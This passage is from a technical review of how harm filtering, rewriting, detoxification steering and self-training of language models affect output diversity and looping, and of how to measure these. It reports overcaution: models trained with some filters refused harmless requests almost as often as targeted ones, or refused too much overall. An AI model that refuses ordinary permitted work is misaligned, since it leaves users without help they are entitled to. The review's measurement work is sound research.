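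Each extra pass over the training data makes the model more likely to reproduce documents from it. Developers usually delete duplicates for this reason, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes doing "to mitigate memorization risks". With a fixed training budget, a strict filter brings back some of the repetition because the model makes more passes over the documents that remain. The effect is probably slight at 1.09 passes, but *Deep Ignorance* did not test it separately, and comparing a strict filter with a mild one would not separate the effect of strictness from that of repetition.

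The effect of repetition within documents on looping is better established. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the texts in each of five collections by seq-rep-2, the two-word version of seq-rep-4. They then cut each collection into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition in their training text more than tenfold.

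The same pattern appeared in the larger Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning. When the training instructions had a seq-rep-2 of 5.5 percent, the model's outputs scored 15.1 percent. When the instructions were made from Wikipedia text and scored 10.3 percent, its outputs scored 54.1 percent. The two sets also differ in style and subject, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. Still, a harm filter could make looping worse if it removes chatty forum posts and keeps formulaic legal or encyclopedic prose, or reduce looping if it removes repetitive spam. A developer can check this before training by comparing seq-rep-2 in the kept and removed documents.

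Some developers rewrite harmful documents rather than delete them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little harmful content as possible. They then used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite harmful pages as safer ones, producing more than 100 billion tokens. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a gentle conversation between a parent and a child.

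Rewriting keeps the subject in the training data, but it replaces many human writers with a single model. Maini and colleagues used twelve prompts, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, to vary the results. It is unclear whether twelve formats are enough, since the model of Shao and colleagues lost half of its distinct-2 after training on rewritten posts. With all their measures together, including examples of refusals, Maini and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, but their model became modestly less helpful because it refused too much.

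### Broken answers on the filtered subject

Rathi and Radford's experiment shows what can happen when a filter removes almost everything on a subject from the training data. They trained their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) to chat, then asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers three to four times less coherent than the baseline's, while document filtering harmed them less. On general instructions the filtered models did almost as well as the baseline, although this result comes from a single training run.

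Some of the published answers repeat the same phrase in a loop. Asked about botulism, a model trained with token filtering described "a cell division followed by a cell division" over and over. The milder document filter also produced loops, including an answer that said the types of lung cancer include "lung cancer, lung cancer, and lung cancer". Rathi and Radford published samples and coherence ratings but no repetition rate, so the frequency of such loops is unknown.

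Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained the same chat models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering declined harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Refusals are polite and coherent, but if a model gives the same one to most requests, its output has very little diversity. The model trained on text with placeholders in place of medical tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests.

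These results probably overstate the risk from toxicity filters. Rathi and Radford point out that a medical filter removes the vocabulary of a subject, whereas most of the words in toxic text still appear elsewhere in the training data. They use this difference to explain why refusal training worked on medicine. It also suggests that a toxicity filter is less likely to leave a topic on which the model can only repeat the question.

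### When toxic data made detoxification easier

Filtering toxic text out of training data may have a drawback that appears only later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice. They then tried several ways to detoxify the models, mainly steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.

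The table shows average Perspective scores (0 to 100) for continuations of prompts from two test sets. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary web text, converted from the reported loss.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
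| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

The model trained on some toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before steering, but less toxic after steering at nearly every setting. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity along directions it also uses for other concepts, so steering disturbs those concepts too. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity from activations more accurately in the model trained with 25 percent toxic data, though only by about one percentage point on average.

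Training on toxic data helped when steering was weak, but its benefit under strong steering is uncertain. With weak steering, which hardly raised perplexity, the toxic-data model did better than the clean model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering brought its ToxiGen score down to 2.6, the lowest in the table, but almost doubled its perplexity, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar perplexity. At a perplexity of about 17 to 18, the toxic-data model scored much lower than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but no lower on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

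Another limitation of the design is that the models with more toxic data also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, because the amount of clean text stayed constant. Steering worked best at 10 percent toxic data and less well beyond that, so the gain did not simply grow with the extra training. Toxic data also helped with DPO, lowering the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5, but made little difference with ordinary fine-tuning.

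Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that toxic text might add linguistic diversity to the training data, but they do not report whether the models' outputs became more diverse.

### What the recent studies measured

The main results of these studies contain hardly any evidence on diversity or repetition, whatever else they establish about filtering.

| Work | Change to the training data | Tests of the finished models |
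|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Removed documents related to biological threats | Multiple-choice and sentence-completion tests, resistance to attacks |
| Maini and colleagues | Filtered and rewrote harmful pages, added refusals | Standard benchmarks, attack success, excessive refusals, robustness to fine-tuning |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical documents or tokens | Loss on articles, multiple choice, judged relevance, coherence and correctness |
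| Li, Chen and colleagues | Added toxic text to clean text | Toxicity of continuations, loss on web text, general knowledge |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Compared what seven filters remove | None, as they trained no models |

*Deep Ignorance* reports no loss of general ability, meaning that filtered models answered test questions as well as unfiltered ones. A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write a hundred nearly identical essays. Of the five works, only Rathi and Radford's used a judge to rate the coherence of free-form answers, and the judge rated each answer separately. Korbak and colleagues' 2023 six-way comparison did measure diversity under filtering.

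Laboratories disclose even less about their own models. *Deep Ignorance* noted in August 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harm, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and listed ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports did not mention such filtering. The *Beam* report of November 2026 names the categories it filtered but gives no figures for them.

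### Filtering a model's own outputs

Developers also filter text that a model has written and train the next version on what passes. If they repeat this for several rounds, the narrowing can compound.

It does not have to. If a perfect filter simply accepts or rejects, the model writes only accepted text after the first round, and a second round changes nothing. The trouble starts when the selection ranks acceptable texts against one another. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which the model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking a candidate $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a reward such as a harmlessness score. With very many candidates per pick, each round gives

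$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

Suppose 90 percent of a model's outputs are lively prose with a reward of 0.9, and 10 percent are bland prose with a reward of 1.0. Both are acceptable. Each round multiplies the odds of bland prose by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. After 22 rounds the two are equally common, and after 50 rounds 94 percent of the output is bland.

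Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop ends with the original distribution restricted to the texts with the highest reward, as long as the original model gave those texts some probability. This has the same form as the perfect filter, but with a much smaller accepted set. The remaining diversity depends on how many texts share the highest reward. Many do if the reward is a yes-or-no label, but almost none do if it is a classifier score with several decimal places.

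Mixing in original data at every round limits the narrowing. If half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution, no text can fall below half its original probability. The KL divergence of the original distribution from the new one then cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many rounds follow.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, compared ways of filtering a model's training documents over six rounds, though none of them was a harm filter. In each round, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. Its writing became more repetitive even when the 40 were chosen at random, so retraining a model on its own output narrows its writing even without a filter that prefers narrow text. Keeping the documents during which the model had been least certain of its next token made little difference. After six rounds, distinct-3 was only 7 percent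 higher than with random choice, a difference that chance could explain. Keeping the documents that repeated themselves least, judged from the text alone, raised distinct-3 by 42 percent and vocabulary by 30 percent relative to random choice, and lowered repetition of four-word sequences by 19 percent.

The third filter's success is unsurprising, because it selected for nearly the same property that these measures capture. Mitchell attributes the second filter's failure to the model's uncertainty, which depended mostly on how familiar the topic was and hardly at all on how varied the document was. A filter that uses a harm score does not protect against this kind of narrowing either.

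Errors in the filter also compound. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports an experiment in which Qwen-1.5-7B repeatedly trained on its own filtered solutions to school mathematics problems. Pass@k held steady over the rounds when the filter used the true answers, but declined at high $k$ when a larger but fallible model checked the solutions. The decline occurred because, on some questions, Qwen settled on wrong answers that the checker accepted. Similarly, a model trained on text filtered by a harm classifier could settle on whatever the classifier wrongly rates as good, such as empty or looping text.

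A steady Pass@k does not rule out less varied wording. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that answers became less varied in their word sequences, meanings and equations over rounds of self-training, whether the answers were correct or incorrect.

Human-written data could also be filtered repeatedly. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2025) suggests training a model on filtered data, using that model to filter the data again, and continuing until the filter removes nothing more. If each pass removes a fraction $f$ of the remaining harmful text, $(1-f)^n$ of the original amount is left after $n$ passes. Mistakes compound in the same way, so if each new model wrongly rejected 2 percent of the remaining harmless documents, ten passes would remove 18 percent of them. Young offers a lower bound on how much useful text survives, but the bound ignores such mistakes. An empty collection contains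 no harmful text, but it would violate the bound in most cases because it contains no useful text either.

Young has not tested the idea and acknowledges that it may fail if models need to see harmful text to recognise it. The 4chan experiment gives some reason for concern, because the models that had seen more toxic text were consistently better at detecting it. A model trained on ever cleaner data might become a worse filter with each pass and start to reject documents for being unusual.

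## Choosing and computing the measures

Most measures of diversity and repetition are simple word counts. They are easy to misread because repetition within an output and similarity between outputs have to be measured separately.

### Repetition within one output

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. Let $G_n(y)$ be the list of all n-grams in an output $y$, repeats included, and let $U_n(y)$ be the set of different ones. Then

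$$\text{distinct-}n(y) = \frac{|U_n(y)|}{|G_n(y)|}, \qquad \text{seq-rep-}n(y) = 1 - \frac{|U_n(y)|}{|G_n(y)|}.$$

Computing either measure involves sliding a window of $n$ words along each output, counting the total and distinct n-grams, and averaging the result over all outputs. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) note in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that seq-rep-n can be 0 but never reaches 1, because at least one n-gram is always new. A 100-word output has 97 four-word sequences, so a single word repeated 100 times has a seq-rep-4 of $1 - 1/97$, or 0.99.

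Loops are easier to detect with $n = 4$ than with $n = 1$, because ordinary writing often reuses single words. In the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used, 49 percent of words had already occurred in the preceding 128 words, but hardly any four-word sequences were repeats. Korbak and colleagues measured degeneration with distinct-1 within each sample, which is affected by both loops and the harmless repetition of "the" and "of".

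Even seq-rep-4 mainly measures exact repeats. Welleck and colleagues published three looping samples with their scores. One that repeated "We're going to crash" scored 0.787, and one that kept listing "Portuguese" scored 0.744. The third, a sports biography that repeatedly said a player was named to some team, each time with a new date, scored only 0.277, although a reader would find it nearly as tedious.

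An average can also hide the worst cases. A mean seq-rep-4 of 0.05 could mean that every output repeats itself a little, or that one output in twenty is almost entirely a loop. Reporting the share of outputs above a cut-off, such as 0.5, distinguishes these cases.

Seq-rep-4 is weaker evidence of better writing if the model was trained to lower it. Lagutin and colleagues combined unlikelihood training with a direct reward for low seq-rep-4, which reduced the score of a small GPT-2's greedy outputs to 0.005, about the level of human text. Judging whether such a model writes better requires other measures.

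### Variety across outputs

Pooled distinct-n applies the same count to a whole collection of outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$\text{pooled distinct-}n = \frac{|U_n(y_1) \cup \dots \cup U_n(y_m)|}{|G_n(y_1)| + \dots + |G_n(y_m)|}.$$

An n-gram that appears once in each of 50 outputs adds 1 to the top of this fraction and 50 to the bottom, so the measure falls when outputs share phrases or when a single output repeats itself.

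Unigram entropy, $H$, is the entropy of the word frequencies in the pool, where each word's probability is its count divided by the total word count. $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common words that would give the same entropy. Korbak and colleagues computed unigram entropy over 2,048 samples.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that measures how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. Take one output, $y_i$, and treat all the others as its references. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, let $P_n(y_i)$ be the share of its n-grams that also occur in a reference, counting each n-gram no more often than it occurs in any one reference. Then combine the four shares and average over the outputs:

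$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i \,\bigl(P_1(y_i)\,P_2(y_i)\,P_3(y_i)\,P_4(y_i)\bigr)^{1/4}.$$

The factor $b_i$ lowers the score when the output is shorter than its references and is 1 otherwise. A self-BLEU of 1 means the outputs are copies of one another, and 0 means they share no sequence of four words. Many programs add a small correction so that a single missing match does not make the score zero. A number after the name gives the length of the longest n-gram, so the self-BLEU-5 that Korbak and colleagues reported uses sequences of up to five words.

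### Two sets worked by hand

Set A consists of "the cat sat down" three times. Set B consists of "no no no no", "yes yes yes yes" and "go go go go". Both contain 12 words.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 within each output | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Seq-rep-1 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Pooled distinct-1 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Pooled distinct-2 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
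| Unigram entropy | log 4 = 1.39 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| Self-BLEU | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Set A's outputs are all the same, but none repeats a word, so the set would get a perfect score if judged only by within-output distinct-1. Set B's outputs are each repetitive but differ from one another, so the set would seem perfectly diverse if judged only by self-BLEU.

Pooled distinct-2 is the same for both sets because it falls for loops and copies alike, so it cannot show which caused the drop. Unigram entropy is worse because it can miss copying entirely. Copying a text leaves the shares of its words unchanged, so "the cat sat down" has an entropy of 1.39 whether it appears once or three thousand times. A model that wrote the same long, well-worded essay every time would have a high unigram entropy. An evaluation therefore needs at least one measure of repetition within outputs and one of overlap between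 them.

### Several quantities under one name

Papers use "distinct" for both the within-output and the pooled measure, and Set A shows how much the two can differ. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) defines distinct-n within "a text", as Korbak and colleagues did. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) and *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compute it over a set of responses to one prompt, and the latter uses ten responses per prompt. Other papers pool a model's responses to many prompts.

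Distinct-1 also has an older name, the type-token ratio. *PBBQ* (2025), a paper presenting a Persian-language test of social bias, removes common function words before computing the ratio, which raises the result. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) adds up distinct-n for $n$ from 1 to 4, so its score can approach 4.

Shaib and colleagues also join all the outputs into one string before counting, which creates n-grams that no output contains. In Set B, joining would add "no yes" and "yes go" and raise pooled distinct-2 from 0.33 to 0.45. Counting n-grams within each output and then pooling the counts avoids this.

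Self-BLEU also has two versions. The formula above compares each output with all the others at once, while some papers compare outputs two at a time and average the scores. The number of outputs affects the two versions differently.

### Length and number of outputs

Distinct-n falls as text gets longer, even if the style stays the same. Every extra word raises the total, but only new words raise the count of different words. In the 1940s, psychologists who used the ratio of different words to total words to study children's speech found that children who talked more scored lower. A model that learns to write short answers during safety training can therefore appear more diverse afterward.

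Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words, $N$, by the number that one would expect in $C$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

Suppose a model uses 400 different words in a 1,000-word pool and 9,000 in a 100,000-word pool. Pooled distinct-1 falls from 0.40 to 0.09. With $V = 30{,}522$, the vocabulary size Liu and colleagues used, EAD falls only from 0.41 to 0.31.

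Liu and colleagues tested EAD on ten methods for training dialogue models, with crowdworkers rating sets of 15 responses. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.42 for plain distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles the gain was small, from 0.62 to 0.65. The correction helps, but they tested only ten methods and dropped workers whose ratings differed too much from the average. They also found that EAD still declined with length on text from Twitter, perhaps because its users pack more into short messages.

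The EAD correction also has little effect on short outputs or longer n-grams. For a single output of 100 words, the expected number of different words is 99.8, so EAD and distinct-1 are practically equal. For longer n-grams, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* replaces $V$ with $V^n$, which is about 930 million for word pairs. Even in a pool of a million pairs, the correction then changes the score by only 0.05 percent.

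Cutting all outputs to the same length is more dependable. Shaib and colleagues did this with news articles and summaries, using the compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text. Human-written articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.62, while human-written summaries, averaging 52 words, scored 2.28. After they cut every text to the length of the shortest, the scores were 2.27 and 2.19, so about three-quarters of the gap had come from length. The ranking of the models also changed. StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, scored as the most repetitive before the cut, but Llama-2 scored as the most repetitive afterwards.

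Bestgen's review of vocabulary measures for essays by learners of English found that cutting texts to one length removes the length effect but makes the result depend on the length chosen. Repeating the calculation at a second length would show whether the ranking of the models holds. Cutting also removes any loop that starts after the cut, so looping outputs need to be counted separately on the full texts.

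Discarding very short outputs can also distort the measures. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training text, discards every text under 100 words, cuts the others to exactly 100, and uses 105 rewritings per article. This makes for a clean comparison of training texts. In a test of safety training, though, the results should include the number of discarded texts, because those might be the broken ones.

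The number of outputs matters most for self-BLEU. Suppose one output is "a dog ran home" and the score uses n-grams of up to two words. Compared with "a dog sat down" alone, the output shares two of its four words and one of its three word pairs, which gives a score of 0.41. If "the cat ran home" joins the references, all four words and two of the three pairs have a match, and the score doubles to 0.82. The score rises because more references offer more chances of a match, even though the first two outputs are no more alike than before. Models' scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed from the same number of outputs. The version that averages over pairs does not drift upward in this way.

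Self-BLEU also depends on the prompts. Shaib and colleagues computed it on summaries of 500 different news articles, and most models scored between 0 and 0.002, since texts about different events share few long phrases. Scores that low make a loss of diversity hard to detect. Generating several outputs per prompt gives more overlap to measure.

### Compression ratio

A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. Shaib and colleagues put all of a model's outputs into one file and compute

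$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of the original file}}{\text{size of the compressed file}}.$$

A higher ratio means more repetition. Some papers use the opposite convention (*SPA* treats lower values as more redundant), so a number is ambiguous without its formula.

The compression ratio is quick to compute, whereas Shaib and colleagues estimated that self-BLEU and other pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours for a collection of about 50,000 instructions. The ratio also correlated with most of the word-based measures they tried, though not with self-BLEU. When they replaced each word with its part of speech before compressing the text, the ratio separated human from machine summaries better than any other measure. This version can detect a model that changes its words but keeps its sentence patterns.

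Like pooled distinct-n, the compression ratio doesn't distinguish loops within one output from copies across outputs. It also depends on the order of the texts, because gzip finds repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words, and misses the repetition between identical outputs that are further apart. Grouping the outputs by prompt, in the same order for every model, reduces this problem.

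Shaib and colleagues did not test any of these measures against human judgements. They analysed stories that people had written alone, with GPT-3 or with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The stories had nearly the same average length, and those written alone were the most diverse by every measure. The compression ratios were 2.90 for stories written alone, 2.94 for those written with GPT-3 and 3.06 for those written with the instruction-trained version.

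### Paraphrases and embeddings

Measures that count words score a paraphrase as new material. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five differently worded replies to a question, with meanings that were either varied or much the same. One low-diversity set answered a question about what someone had missed with "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three similar replies. Distinct-n could not separate such sets from those whose answers differed in meaning. It tracked changes in temperature well, so Tevet and Berant concluded that decoding settings mostly affect wording and not meaning.

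Embedding-based measures try to close this gap. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average distance between all pairs of outputs. A newer one is the Vendi score. Put the similarities between all $m$ outputs into a table $K$, with 1 for a text compared with itself, find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ of $K/m$, and compute

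$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The score can be read as the effective number of different outputs. Three identical texts, as in Set A, give a score of 1. Three texts with no similarity to each other give 3, and two copies plus one unrelated text give 1.9.

Two models can have nearly the same mean pairwise distance but very different Vendi scores. If one model writes 50 copies of one essay and 50 copies of another that is entirely unlike it (distance 1), the mean pairwise distance is about 0.5. If a second model writes 100 different essays, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, its mean is also 0.5. The Vendi score is 2 for the first model and about 19 for the second.

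Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. The average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it.

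Their results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected changes in the number of topics poorly with two models and reasonably well with a third. A model built to represent writing style did not capture differences in topic at all. The choice of embedding model is therefore part of the measure. The test is also limited because it used single sentences from one source and treated Wikipedia's topic labels, rather than human ratings, as the truth.

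### Nonsense that scores as diverse

A string of random characters repeats no words and shares nothing with other random strings, so it gets a distinct-1 of 1, a self-BLEU of 0 and a very high entropy. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, measured how far this problem extends. They had language models write sets of four sentences around a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They then replaced some sentences with paraphrases, shuffled the words, or asked for grammatical nonsense. The table gives average scores for sets written by GPT-4-turbo. Zhang and colleagues subtracted self-BLEU from 1, so higher means more diverse in every column.

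| Set of four sentences | 1 − self-BLEU-3 (%) | Distinct-4 (%) | Mean embedding distance (%) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 | 2.67 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 64.2 | 90.9 | 20.0 | 2.08 |
| Normal, with words shuffled | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 | 2.72 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 | 2.59 |

Shuffling made the sentences meaningless and raised every score. The embedding measures rose only slightly, but mean embedding distance was far higher for grammatical nonsense than for normal text. So embedding measures still require a separate check that the text makes sense.

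Zhang and colleagues also compared 12 measures with diversity ratings from GPT-4o. Self-BLEU-3 matched GPT-4o's ratings on which of two sets of sentences was more diverse in 48 to 53 percent of cases, no better than chance. Distinct-4 matched them in 62 to 69 percent of cases and the embedding measures in 72 to 81 percent.

These averages understate how well self-BLEU works on good-quality text. When both sets were of good quality, self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o in 67 to 74 percent of cases. With shuffled or nonsensical sets, it agreed in only 28 to 40 percent, so it usually picked the wrong one. Part of that failure comes from the test's design, because GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as diversity. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o's choices 80.6 percent of the time, but the 70 pairs they checked were all of good quality. On another task, explaining why a statement made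 no sense, self-BLEU-3 and the best embedding measure both scored about 77 percent.

Researchers making a safety comparison need to count broken outputs separately before they interpret a diversity score. Otherwise, a model that has begun to write gibberish may appear to have become more diverse.

### Comparison with human text

Perplexity under an independent language model can help identify gibberish, because the model assigns very low probability to random characters. Repetitive loops have low perplexity, so the target is the perplexity of human text, as Holtzman and colleagues argued. The human text should be of the same kind and length as the outputs. The average can still be close to the target if half the outputs are loops and half are gibberish, so the spread of values also matters.

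The perplexity a model assigns to human text is a different quantity. Tevet and Berant point out that it captures some diversity. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" has infinite perplexity as soon as the test data contain any other reply. But a model that gives every word the same probability would be extremely diverse and also have very high perplexity. This measure also doesn't reflect the decoding settings.

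MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a collection of model outputs with a collection of human texts. It turns all the texts into embeddings, sorts them into clusters, and records the share of human texts, $P$, and of model texts, $Q$, in each cluster. It then forms mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ and plots the points

$$\bigl(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\bigr)$$

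for all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the shares match exactly. It falls if the model writes texts unlike any human text, and also if the model leaves out kinds of text that people write.

MAUVE is sensitive to both nonsense and lost variety, but a low score does not show which occurred. The score also changes with the embedding model, the number of clusters and the number of texts, and it needs a few thousand outputs to be stable. The choice of human texts is especially important in a safety comparison, because if they include insults, a model that has stopped writing insults scores lower. The human texts should include only what the developer would accept from the model.

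### Asking people

Tevet and Berant found that people judged diversity of meaning much better than any automatic measure of the time. But raters in their pilot study gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets, so the researchers had raters judge the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when scoring diversity. They also found that raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses, and that rating a whole set once worked better than rating the similarity of each pair. Raters could not reliably separate variety of wording from variety of meaning.

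Even trained raters often disagree. The five annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model can replace them, but its judgments depend on how the question is posed. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87 percent of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They got usable results by having it score each set from 1 to 5 and averaging five runs.

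### A small set to report

Five measures cover the main kinds of damage without much overlap.

| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Output length, with the share of empty or very short outputs | Finds a model that has stopped writing, and shows whether the other scores are comparable |
| Seq-rep-4, as a mean and as the share of outputs above 0.5 | Finds loops within single outputs |
| Self-BLEU, over a fixed number of outputs per prompt, cut to one length | Finds phrases and whole texts that the model reuses across outputs |
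| Vendi score with a named embedding model | Finds outputs with the same meaning in different words |
| Perplexity of the outputs under an independent model, with a sample that people read | Finds nonsense, which can raise the other diversity scores |

All five measures should also be computed on human text of the same kind and length, because few of them have a natural target value. Human text contains some repetition, so scores better than those of human text on all five would be grounds for suspicion.

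Pooled distinct-n and unigram entropy are optional and useful mainly for comparison with older papers. Pooled distinct-n mixes repetition within outputs with similarity between them, which seq-rep-4 and self-BLEU measure separately, and unigram entropy cannot detect copies. The compression ratio can replace self-BLEU when there are too many outputs to compare in pairs. Graph Entropy did better than the Vendi score in tests by Su and colleagues, but the Vendi score is easier to explain because it gives an effective number of outputs.

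Developers should choose their measures before they see the results. There are so many measures and possible settings that a developer who chose afterwards could nearly always find one on which the safer model showed no loss. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a study of story writing, treats diversity as something no single score captures and fixes a set of measures in advance.

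## Setting up a fair comparison

Two models can appear equally diverse in one test and differ widely in diversity in another, depending on the baseline, prompts, decoding settings, training strength and number of samples. Researchers should settle all of these before measuring.

### The baseline and a random-discard control

The natural baseline is a model with the same architecture and standard training on the same number of tokens. Research on data quality already uses this kind of baseline. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens with a baseline trained on randomly drawn text, and *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) keeps everything the same except the choice of documents.

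When data are limited, a filtered model trained on as many tokens as the baseline has to repeat documents more often. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens, plans to train on 100 billion, and uses a filter that removes 20 percent. The filtered model then sees each remaining document 1.25 times on average, while the baseline sees each document once. A third model, trained for just as long on a random 80 percent of the data, can serve as a control. Any difference between it and the baseline comes from having fewer documents and more repetition, while any difference between it and the filtered model comes from which documents the filter removed. If the developer has enough spare data to replace everything the filter removes, no documents repeat and the control is unnecessary.

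The control is most useful for strict filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that common filtering steps for web text leave between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the tokens. At 2.1 percent, a model would need 48 passes over the filtered data to train on as many tokens as the original collection held. The random discard should remove the same share of tokens as the filter, not the same share of documents, because harmful documents may be longer or shorter than average.

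Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a control on fine-tuning data in *Alignment Forecasting*. Their filter removed 244 conversations out of 1,000 because they seemed likely to teach a model bad behaviour, and the control removed 244 at random. The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning then raised the share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No filter | Filter | Random discard |
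|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On the first two models, the choice of which conversations to delete clearly mattered. On GPT-4.1, the filter seemed to help slightly, but deleting conversations at random helped more. Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for this. Without the random-deletion control, they would have credited the filter with the whole improvement.

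Unlikelihood training keeps all the training data, so its closest control is masking the same passages, which differs only in having no penalty. A comparison of unlikelihood training with gradient ascent should also give both methods the same amount of harmful text. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge, does this for one of its rival methods by matching the number of medical tokens.

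### Which prompts to use

A comparison needs unprompted samples, ordinary prompts and prompts likely to draw harmful text, since damage may appear with only one of them. Unprompted samples can reveal that a model has dropped some subjects, because no prompt sets the topic. Ordinary prompts, such as questions or story openings, are closest to normal use. Prompts likely to draw harmful text test the contexts where a filter removed the most or a penalty was strongest. Rathi and Radford's filtered chat models did almost as well as the baseline on general instructions and fell into loops only on health questions.

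Using several kinds of prompt also helps to separate general damage from damage tied to the unwanted text. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) trained models to forget the birthplaces of invented people, then tested them on people no model had learned about. Negative preference optimization lowered the log-probability of the correct city by 10 to 17 nats even for the people no model had learned about. The drop was 8 to 32 nats larger for the people the models were meant to forget. In a safety comparison, ordinary prompts can serve as the control.

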